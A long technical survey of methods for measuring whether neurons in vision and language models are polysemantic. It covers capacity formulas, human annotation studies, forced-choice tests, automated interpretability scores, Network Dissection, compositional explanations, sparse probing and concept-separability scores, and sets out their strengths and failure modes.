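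Both papers illustrate this with two features and two neurons. At first, feature A points along neuron 1 and feature B along neuron 2. After a 45-degree rotation, A is (0.71, 0.71) and B is (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron's responses to the two features are equal in size. By that measure, both neurons are as polysemantic as a neuron with two features can be. But the two directions are still at right angles, so each feature has a capacity of 1 and there is no superposition. Rotating back recovers both features exactly.

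This example works for a layer without an activation function, or for the sums that enter one. If the neurons use ReLU with no offset, the −0.71 becomes zero, and neuron 1 responds only to A. If two such ReLU neurons both fire for both features, all the weights are positive, so the two directions have a positive dot product and cannot be at right angles. In the earlier example of features with activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), each feature has a capacity of 25/(25 + 16), or about 0.61, although the layer has only two features for its two dimensions. So a capacity below 1 does not show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

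### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of neurons

Features can also share a neuron by accident, even when neurons are plentiful. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier post about the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism using a small network trained to reproduce its input, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer. A feature stored as (1, 0) has a penalty of 1, while the same feature stored as (0.71, 0.71) has a penalty of about 1.41, so storing each feature in a single neuron reduces the penalty.

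The network starts with random weights. For each feature, the pull towards accurate reconstruction is proportional to the size of a weight, while the penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight for it.

With n features and m neurons, the chance that two given features start out with the same best neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so about n²/2m of them collide. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one is pushed out. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU at the output removes the interference, so both can stay. About half of collisions have opposite signs, which gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons.

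With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons when there are 256 neurons in total, and four when there are 4,096. Experiments across this range supported it. Adding neurons is an inefficient remedy because some collisions remain likely until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, which here is about 65,000.

Whether these neurons count as polysemantic depends on the measure. Each responds 1 to one feature and −1 to the other, as in the last row of the table. The ratio that ignores negative responses would give such a neuron a perfect score, even though it is a textbook case of incidental polysemanticity. The capacity formula would give each feature ½, the same value as when two features share a dimension because there is no room for both.

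The training data contained only one feature at a time, and a reader of the post objected that the result probably depended on this. If both features were present, their activations would cancel, and the network would have a reason to separate them. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often appeared together. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much rotation, chance and superposition each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

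### Why the formulas do not carry over to language models

Computing any of these scores for a language model requires a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues said they invented data because they lacked such a list, and this has not changed much. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) write in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers usually have no access to the true features or to how a network represents them.

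The scores are sensitive to which features are on the list, so an approximate list can be misleading. Suppose a neuron responds equally to Korean text and to academic citations. If the list includes both, the neuron scores 0.5 on the Jermyn ratio. If it omits citations, the neuron scores 1. Omitting a feature can only raise a neuron's score or leave it the same, as long as the neuron's strongest feature is on the list. Dividing features more finely has the opposite effect, so people who disagree about what counts as a feature can give the same neuron very different scores. A neuron that fires equally for all dogs scores 1 if the list has a single entry for dogs, but 0.01 if it has entries for 100 breeds instead.

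The Jermyn ratio also needs inputs that contain exactly one feature. These are easy to make when each feature is a separate number, but a sentence chosen because it is in Korean also has a topic, a grammar and a tone. Measures of capacity need the directions of the features. Shi and colleagues point out that these are known in toy models, but researchers have to estimate them in a trained network. Some use the latents of a sparse autoencoder in place of the true features, so the result depends on how well the autoencoder found them.

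Elhage and colleagues considered detecting polysemantic neurons without a list of features, by comparing two networks trained on the same data. If networks grouped features at random, the two would put different features together, and a combination found in only one would be suspicious. In their toy models, however, which features shared a dimension depended strongly on which ones tended to occur together in the data. Two networks could therefore group the same unrelated features, and the comparison would miss that grouping.

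Even with a complete list of features, none of these formulas accounts for how closely two features are related. A neuron that responds equally to cats and dogs scores 0.5, and so does one that responds equally to cats and cars. This does not matter when the features are independent random numbers, because no two are more alike than any others.

In real data, features may share dimensions because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two reasons for sharing. A network might pack marine biology and abstract algebra together because they almost never appear in the same text, or it might put the days of the week in one shared space because their order matters. The paper's simplest example places rock, paper and scissors at the corners of a triangle, which gives each a dimensionality of ⅔. Three unrelated features would get the same value if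 the network arranged them in the same way.

Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between features can be useful in a toy network trained on more realistic data. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. In the trained network, related words often had overlapping directions. The presence of "December", for instance, helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", because the two words tend to appear together. The capacity formula treats this overlap the same way as interference between unrelated words.

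One could assign each pair of features a similarity s between 0 and 1 and multiply each weaker response by 1 − s before adding it to the denominator. If cats and dogs have a similarity of 0.9, a neuron that responds to both at 0.5 scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If cats and cars have a similarity of 0, the cat-and-car neuron stays at 0.5. This gives the ranking most people would want, but it depends on someone supplying the similarities.

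## Human judgement as the test

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so researchers have often asked people to judge whether its neurons are polysemantic. In the simplest test, someone reads the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly and looks for one rule that explains them. If they find one, they count the neuron as monosemantic.

### Anthropic's SoLU experiment

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used this test to find out whether a new activation function would make a language model's neurons less polysemantic. The function, SoLU, multiplies each weighted sum x_i by a fraction that depends on all the sums in the layer:

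SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j).

The fractions add up to 1 and the largest sums get most of the total, so large values suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A value of 4 on a single neuron stays almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The researchers hoped this would lead the model to represent features with their own neurons.

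Three members of the team judged the neurons. For each one, they typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with shades of red showing how strongly the neuron fired on each token. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples of acceptable rules.

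The team compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from one to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and drew 60 neurons from each model. Another 60 came from a control model, for a total of 660. The annotators saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from.

In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer models, 33% and 42% passed. With 60 neurons tested per model, that is 20 neurons against 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. One possibility they suggested was that neurons in larger models stand for more sophisticated concepts, which people cannot recognise in two minutes. If so, some of the neurons that failed did have a single meaning.

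The annotators also differed. All three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons, but two passed about 40% of the ordinary neurons and the third only about 20%. In a later discussion, the third annotator seemed to have a higher bar and to be less willing to ignore small activations. The measured benefit of SoLU was therefore about 20 or 40 percentage points depending on the annotator, which shows that a loose standard can change the result of a comparison even when it applies equally to both groups.

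### What a quick look can miss

Elhage and colleagues said they measured only whether annotators could find a plausible interpretation of a neuron after looking at it briefly. They expected false positives, where an explanation looks right but would fail closer inspection, and false negatives, where a simple explanation exists but nobody finds it in time. They also noted that annotators saw almost no negative examples, meaning texts that fit the supposed rule but don't activate the neuron. A neuron that fires on "apple" only in recipes would therefore look like a general "apple" neuron. This mistake matters little for counting meanings, because the neuron still has one meaning, though a narrower one.

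The 80% rule causes more trouble. A neuron passes if 16 of its 20 strongest firings are on "apple" and four are on poetry, but fails if the split is 15 and five. There is also no limit on how broad a category can be, so the annotator decides whether concert reviews, song lyrics and instructions for tuning a piano all count as "music".

The most serious problem is that annotators only saw strong activations, and the design of the models in this experiment made that worse. SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30–50% smaller. To fix this, the team added a LayerNorm after it, which shifts and rescales a layer's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Annotators looked at the activations before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the model uses the ones after it.

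Suppose a layer has four neurons. If the weighted sums are (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU gives about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), and if they are (1, 1, 0, 0), it gives about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). An annotator looking at the first neuron would see activations of 3.79 and 0.37, and might reasonably ignore the smaller one. After LayerNorm, the two activations are 1.73 and 1. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look negligible to the annotator and still have a large effect on the model.

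There is some evidence that this happened. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples, from before and after LayerNorm, by whether they fitted this description. After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to occur on unrelated text. The researcher was not blinded and the exercise was informal, but the team thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

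Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least when researchers try to make the strong activations cleaner. SoLU was such an attempt, so part of its higher pass rate may come from moving other features into weaker activations that the annotators did not see.

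### Judging the whole range of activations

Bricken and colleagues tried to correct this when they compared the neurons of their small language model with the latents of their sparse autoencoder. They divided the range between zero and a unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, then scored the intervals without knowing whether a unit was a neuron or a latent.

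The annotator first had to form an interpretation of the unit and then award points:

- up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the activating tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how well it fits the next tokens that the unit makes more likely
- 1 if some of those effects do not fit but are clearly separate in size from those that do
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation is

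The maximum score is 14, because a unit whose effects all fit cannot earn the single point. Bricken and colleagues considered a unit that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about the unit.

This is much better evidence than a glance at 20 snippets, especially because it checks how a unit affects the model's output as well as what makes it fire. But the score does not measure how many meanings a unit has. A very vague interpretation could get full marks for everything except specificity and score 11. A score of 0 could mean that a neuron has many meanings, or that it has one the annotator failed to recognise. The method is also slow. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units, and no second annotator checked the scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers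 now often give such work to language models, which write a description of a unit and test the description's predictions.

Once a test includes weak activations, someone also has to decide how much weight to give them. For example, a neuron might fire on 1,000 tokens, with 900 in the lowest of the 11 intervals. Half of those 900 fit the neuron's label. The other 100 are spread evenly over the ten higher intervals, and all of them fit.

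| Weighting | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|
| Top 20 tokens only | 100% |
| Every interval equally | 95% |
| Every token in proportion to its activation | 79% |
| Every token equally | 55% |

The third row assumes that each activation lies in the middle of its interval. With an 80% threshold, the neuron passes under the first two weightings and fails under the others. Bricken and colleagues argue that large activations matter most because they have larger effects on the model's predictions, which is a reason to weight by activation. The last row is relevant to someone who wants to treat any firing of the neuron as an alarm.

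The best example in *Towards Monosemanticity* shows how much the activation level can matter. Only 25% of tokens were in Arabic script when the latent for Arabic script was barely active, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5.

### When the meaning changes with the dataset

The examples also depend on which texts the researcher runs through the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences from four collections most strongly activated particular neurons in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described a historical event, and those from a collection of novels were about characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher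 who used only one of these collections would have found a clear rule, but the rule would have depended on the collection.

Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections of sentences, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

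The annotators did just as well with random directions, where both found a pattern in 82% of the sets. The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of the vector that summarises a sentence in BERT's final layer, rather than neurons in the strict sense. There is little reason to expect those coordinates to be more meaningful than other directions, which makes the result less surprising. But it still casts doubt on the method, because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Finding a common theme is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents that theme.

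Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns, from about 0.6 per set of sentences to 1.6. Barez and colleagues list agreement between people among the measures of whether an explanation is understandable, and suggest Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the 33 random directions, both annotators said yes 27 times, disagreed six times, and never both said no. They agreed 82% of the time, but because they said yes so often, kappa is zero or slightly negative. For the 25 neurons, both said yes 20 times, both said no three times, and they disagreed twice, which gives a kappa of about 0.7. These samples are small, and annotators who agree that there is a pattern may still disagree about what it is.

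According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, and neuron 221's three themes may come from whichever cluster of similar sentences happens to lie furthest along the neuron's axis in each region. They do not conclude that the neuron has three meanings. It might have several, or it might have one that none of the three themes describes.

A more varied dataset may not be enough to prevent the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may avoid it partly because its examples came from at least two parts of a diverse collection of text, but acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. The BERT results suggest that this is common. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations for the same neuron in two collections,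 the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. When the ranges do not overlap, the top ten from the combined collections will all come from one of them, and the theme found in the other will disappear. It is safer to look at each collection separately, and to look at weaker activations too.

### A test with right answers

In all these experiments, the annotators decided for themselves whether they had understood a neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, instead used a task with right and wrong answers, which Borowski and colleagues had introduced in 2021. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it weakly, and has to pick which of two new images, one from each extreme, activates the unit more strongly. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing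 gives 50%.

One study tested 767 units from nine vision models, with about 30 people per unit. Many of the units came from convolution or normalisation layers, so not all were neurons in the sense of an output after an activation function. With photographs as the reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time on average for every model. Optimised images were less helpful.

This fixes several problems with the single-rule test. Participants see negative examples, they cannot pass a unit by imagining a pattern, and nobody has to set a threshold for "interpretable". But the basic version still uses only the most extreme images. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by taking the new images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply, and with optimised images as references they fell almost to chance.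 The training set has over a million images, so more than 10,000 lie above the 99th percentile. Participants' understanding of a unit therefore hardly extended beyond a tiny fraction of the images. Units that scored high on the easy task did not reliably score high on the harder ones.

The harder task may have been unfair, because images that activated a neuron slightly less strongly could belong to a second meaning that the reference images did not show. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak. That rules out a second meaning with its own distinct level of activation, but a neuron that responded to cats and cars with the same range of strengths would also produce a single peak.

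A bigger problem with using the task to test for polysemantic neurons is that participants do not need to find one rule. Suppose the strong reference images for the cat-and-car neuron are five cats and four cars, and the two new images are a cat and a mountain. Anyone can see that the cat is the right answer without knowing what cats and cars have in common.

More generally, suppose that a neuron has k equally common meanings that look nothing like each other. A participant answers correctly if at least one of the nine reference images shows the same meaning as the new image, and otherwise guesses. The expected score is

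1 − ½(1 − 1/k)⁹.

A neuron with two unrelated meanings would score 99.9%, and one with five would score 93%. One with ten would score 81%, about the same as the average for real units. A high score is therefore compatible with a neuron that everyone would call polysemantic. This does not show that real units have ten meanings, since people can also fail because a single meaning is subtle. Zimmermann and colleagues presented the score as a measure of interpretability, and it should not also be used as a count of meanings.

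### Replacing the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a formula, the Machine Interpretability Score. It relies on DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look that was tuned to match human judgements.

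Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of reference images E. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. The first step is to calculate how much closer q is to the strong set:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).

If q⁺ is the new image that really does activate the unit strongly and q⁻ is the other one, the probability of a correct answer is

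p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])).

The value of p is ½ when the two images are equally close to the strong set, relative to the weak one. The constant α sets how quickly p rises as this difference in closeness grows, and the researchers fitted it using 5% of the units that people had scored. The unit's final score is the average of p over 20 tasks.

The formula's scores closely matched human scores, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units and 0.98 for model averages. Because each unit's human score came from only about 30 answers, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82 on individual units. They then used the formula to choose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two models, and recruited 236 new participants. People found the high-scoring units much easier than the low-scoring ones, and the correlation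 on the new data was 0.85. The researchers could then use the formula to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimated would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants.

The choice of similarity measure matters more for single units than for whole models. An earlier version of *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* tried two older measures in place of DreamSim. The correlation with human scores for individual units fell to 0.70 with one and 0.50 with the other, but both still matched the human averages for whole models almost perfectly. A score can therefore be good enough to rank models and still be unreliable for a particular neuron.

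The formula is modelled on how people do the forced-choice task, so it also tolerates several meanings, though to a lesser extent. Suppose two cats have a similarity of 0.8, and a cat has a similarity of 0.2 to anything else. For a pure cat neuron, a new cat image has a Δ of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If half of the strong references are cars, the average similarity to them falls to 0.5 and Δ falls to 0.3. The mixed neuron scores lower because its images look different from one another, so a cutlery neuron whose knives, forks and spoons looked equally different would also score lower, even though its images share a meaning.

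A network with random weights is a useful check because it has not learned any concepts. Before training, one such network scored well above chance on average, probably because even a random filter prefers certain colours or textures, so its top images look alike. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data and then slowly declined. Zimmermann and colleagues warned that people might optimise models for such a score and produce networks that do well on it but are still hard to understand. Something like this may already have happened with SoLU, where the strong activations became cleaner while other features remained in the weak ones.

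### Ease of understanding and number of meanings

The two human tests can disagree about the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. If half the images that most activate the cat-and-car neuron show cats and half show cars, no natural category covers 80% of them, and the neuron fails the single-rule test. But it should score almost perfectly on the forced-choice task.

Both tests tend to miss single meanings that are hard to recognise. The neuron that adds a price to a quantity would probably fail both, as would one that tracks a concept the annotator has never learned. Annotators might recognise some of these meanings if they had more time, but then the share of neurons that pass would depend on the time limit. A result such as "35% of neurons are interpretable" is incomplete without details of who the annotators were, how long they had, which examples they saw and what threshold was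 used.

More recent proposals only partly solve this problem. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as how much it improves people's accuracy in predicting a model's behaviour. This is a sensible test of an explanation, but it doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning, because "cats or cars" would be a very useful explanation of the cat-and-car neuron. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives separate scores for how clear the common theme of a set of examples is and whether the examples contain several distinct meanings, and it compares both scores with human perception in user studies.

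Ease of understanding may still be worth measuring for its own sake. Elhage and colleagues argued that researchers who want to reverse-engineer large parts of a network benefit from neurons they can understand easily. For that purpose, a neuron with one meaning that takes a month to work out is not much better than a polysemantic one.

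## Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

Annotators who judge a neuron decide as they go what counts as one concept. Researchers can settle this in advance by using a dataset in which people have already labelled certain concepts. They then compare each label with the neuron's activations and count the neuron as monosemantic if it detects exactly one of the labelled concepts.

The comparison needs a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing. For each label, precision is the share of the neuron's firings that have the label. Recall is the share of inputs with the label that make the neuron fire. There are two common ways to combine them:

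F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

overlap = (inputs that have the label and make the neuron fire) / (inputs that do either).

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 images out of 10,000.

| Label | Images with the label | Of these, neuron fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 2,000 | 98 | 98% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 500 | 95 | 95% | 19% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
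| Poodle | 50 | 48 | 48% | 96% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Grass | 3,000 | 60 | 60% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The neuron is very precise for "animal" but misses 95% of the animals. The best label is "animal" by precision and "poodle" by the other three measures, although more than half of the firings are not on poodles. Perhaps the neuron detects curly hair, which has no label on the list but would explain the firings on poodles, some other dogs, three sheep and two woolly rugs.

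Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured how well one unit in the image classifier AlexNet detected monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated the unit most strongly, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of 98%. But there were 1,241 monarch images, so the recall was only 5%, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but also far more other images. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, about 99% of the images above it showed something else, partly because other images outnumbered monarchs by about 580 to 1.

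### Early measures for image networks

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used overlap to label the units of image networks automatically. They built a dataset called Broden, in which people had marked more than a thousand concepts, many of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the parts of the images where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the parts that had each label:

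IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area),

with both counts added up over the dataset. IoU stands for "intersection over union". A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04.

This is a lenient standard. IoU is related to precision and recall by 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, so a unit with only 8% precision and 8% recall would pass. By the same standard, the neuron in the table would detect animals, dogs and poodles.

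Bau and colleagues noted that a unit could detect several concepts, but they kept only the top-scoring label for each unit. This suited their aim of counting the different concepts a layer detected, but it discards the evidence that would reveal a polysemantic unit. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues described both as responding to generalisations of a concept, but someone else might call the second polysemantic.

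"Network Dissection" showed that single units in the networks it tested are more meaningful than arbitrary directions. Randomly rotating the 256 units of a late AlexNet layer reduced the number of distinct concepts the layer detected by 80%.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure from neuroscience that needs no threshold. The class selectivity index compares a unit's average activation on its strongest class, μ_max, with its average on all the other classes, μ_rest:

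selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

The class selectivity index is 0 if a unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score.

The opposite error, a high score for a unit that responds to several unrelated classes, matters more for detecting polysemantic neurons. Suppose a unit responds equally to m classes out of K and not at all to the rest. Its selectivity is then (K − m)/(K + m − 2). With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds only to cats and cars scores 0.998, and one that responds to 50 unrelated classes still scores 0.91. These scores are high because most of the other classes do not activate the unit, which keeps their average low. Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed in a late AlexNet layer scored above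 0.9, but those scores are weak evidence of how many of the units had a single meaning.

The measures also differ on which units are selective. Gale and colleagues looked at the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. None reached 75% precision, the standard earlier researchers set for calling a unit an object detector.

### Combining labels

If no single label fits a neuron, a combination might. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection by joining labels with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they added one label at a time and kept the ten best formulas at each step. They tested this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes.

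Network Dissection labelled one of these units "bullring". A longer formula that included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17, which suggested that the unit detected most kinds of sports ground. Across all units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten, but even the longer formulas left most of the units' behaviour unexplained.

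A well-fitting formula doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning. If a neuron fires on all cats and cars and nothing else, and the two take up equal areas, "cat" has an IoU of 0.5 and "cat OR car" has an IoU of 1. If a cutlery neuron fires on all knives, forks and spoons and nothing else, "knife OR fork OR spoon" also scores 1. The score measures only how well the formula matches the inputs the neuron fires on, and OR can join any labels, related or not. Allowing longer formulas also can't lower the best score, because the shorter ones are still available.

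Formula length doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Here the monosemantic neuron needs three labels and the polysemantic one needs two. If the list included "cutlery", the monosemantic neuron would need only one.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. For 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the labels in the formula had no obvious connection. For example, they concluded that the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, which had no label in Broden, although the formula alone makes the unit look polysemantic. The method found the formula automatically, but a person had to look at the pictures to decide what it meant.

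*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) fits separate formulas to different ranges of a neuron's activation, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses how to find the best-fitting formula. Finding a better-fitting formula still doesn't show whether the labels it joins with OR belong together.

### Sparse probing in language models

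Gurnee and colleagues call their simple classifiers sparse probes, because each one uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, the method finds the single neuron that best predicts a label. Raising k shows how much other neurons improve the prediction.

One study searched early layers for neurons that recognise compound words, comparing "social security", for example, with phrases that contained only one of the two words. Many single neurons told these apart almost perfectly. On a much larger collection of text, however, the same neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases that the test had not included. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases.

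Researchers found neurons in middle layers that seemed dedicated to a context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. They thought these neurons were genuinely monosemantic but said this was extremely hard to prove, because one would have to define "French" precisely and then search billions of tokens for a rare second meaning. The French neuron also fired on French names in non-French text.

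A neuron's score also depends on which inputs researchers choose as counterexamples. Suppose a neuron fires on every token in a paper's title and on 1% of other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of both, its precision is 99%. In ordinary text, where perhaps one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, its precision is about 9%. In a less extreme case, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for paper titles, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its firings. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron probably has one meaning slightly broader than the label.

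A probe may need several neurons to predict a label even if none of them is polysemantic. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. Each neuron would have one clear meaning, but none would predict the label well on its own.

### Two recent scores

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, combined several such tests into the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). They take equal numbers of texts with and without a concept, so that guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and train a decision tree to separate them using the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Let a₀ be the accuracy of the best single latent and a₁ the accuracy of the best one left after removing it. Let cᵢ be the accuracy after adding i more latents to the best one. Then

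local = 2(a₀ − a₁)

global = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − a₀)

FMS = a₀ × (local + global) / 2.

The local part of the score is high if no other latent can replace the best one, and the global part is high if extra latents add little to the prediction. A concept scores 1 if one latent predicts it perfectly and no other latent predicts it at all.

Härle and colleagues tested 26 concepts in Llama 3 8B: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as phone numbers. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.27 on average. Its best latent predicted the concept with an accuracy of 0.70, but removing that latent made little difference. An autoencoder trained with the concept labels to assign each concept its own latent scored 0.52 on average.

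The score is useful for finding out whether a concept is concentrated in one latent, but showing that a latent is monosemantic requires knowing whether it responds to only one concept. If two latents each detected French perfectly and nothing else, both would be monosemantic, but the FMS for French would be 0.5 because removing one would leave the other. The bottom of the scale is also misleading. If no latent had any information about a concept, a₀ would be 0.5, the local part 0 and the global part 1, which gives an FMS of 0.25.

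In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and measured how far the lists overlapped. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the language model Gemma 2 2B and 18% in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents. They then argued that such counts can mislead, because a neuron may fire for several concepts but at clearly different strengths. If its activation is always between 10 and 20 for sports and between 30 and 40 for business, one can still tell the topic from its value. They suggested that such a neuron might still be considered monosemantic.

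Their separability score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how different several distributions are. If fᵢ is the distribution of a neuron's activation on concept i, M is the average of these k distributions and H is entropy in bits, the score is

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k ).

The fraction under the square root is the share of the information needed to identify the concept that the activation provides, if all k concepts are equally common. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the activation provides a quarter of that information. The average scores for Gemma 2 2B and two autoencoders were:

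| Labels | Model | Autoencoder, 16,000 latents | Autoencoder, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| 4 news topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| 6 emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| 14 encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| 7 kinds of named entity | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The autoencoder also scored higher than an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. But, as in the BERT study, the models' "neurons" were coordinates of a hidden vector rather than neurons in the strict sense. Fereidouni and colleagues also gave a unit a score of 1 whenever only one of the listed concepts activated it. This probably helps autoencoders, because their latents are usually inactive. At both sizes, the sparser of two autoencoders scored higher on all five sets of labels, and this rule may partly explain why.

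There is good evidence that separability is useful for editing a model. Across models and autoencoders, higher separability scores correlated with more selective removal of a concept when researchers suppressed only some of a unit's activation (r = 0.77).

This score is less convincing as a definition of monosemanticity. A neuron that fires weakly for cats and strongly for cars gets a perfect score if the two ranges never overlap, but describing what it detects still takes two unrelated concepts. A neuron that detects commas has a single meaning, but it would score close to 0 on news topics because commas are about equally common in all of them.

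### The closed list

Like the formulas for known features, any test of this kind can miss a meaning that is not on the list. If the list contains only languages other than English, and the test texts are all prose in those languages, the neuron that responds to both citations and Korean would seem to detect only Korean. Fereidouni and colleagues' rule would give it a separability score of 1.

On ordinary text, the neuron's precision for "Korean" would be low, which can show that something is missing but not whether the unexplained firings come from a second meaning, a broader version of the first, or noise. FMS and the separability score use only the labelled data, so they would not detect the problem.

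A missing label can also make a monosemantic neuron look polysemantic, as with the vertical rails, or leave it matching no label well. Bau and colleagues warned that a unit would score badly if its concept was absent from Broden. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) call the need for labels the main limitation of FMS and a related score. Some researchers have developed scores that don't need labels.

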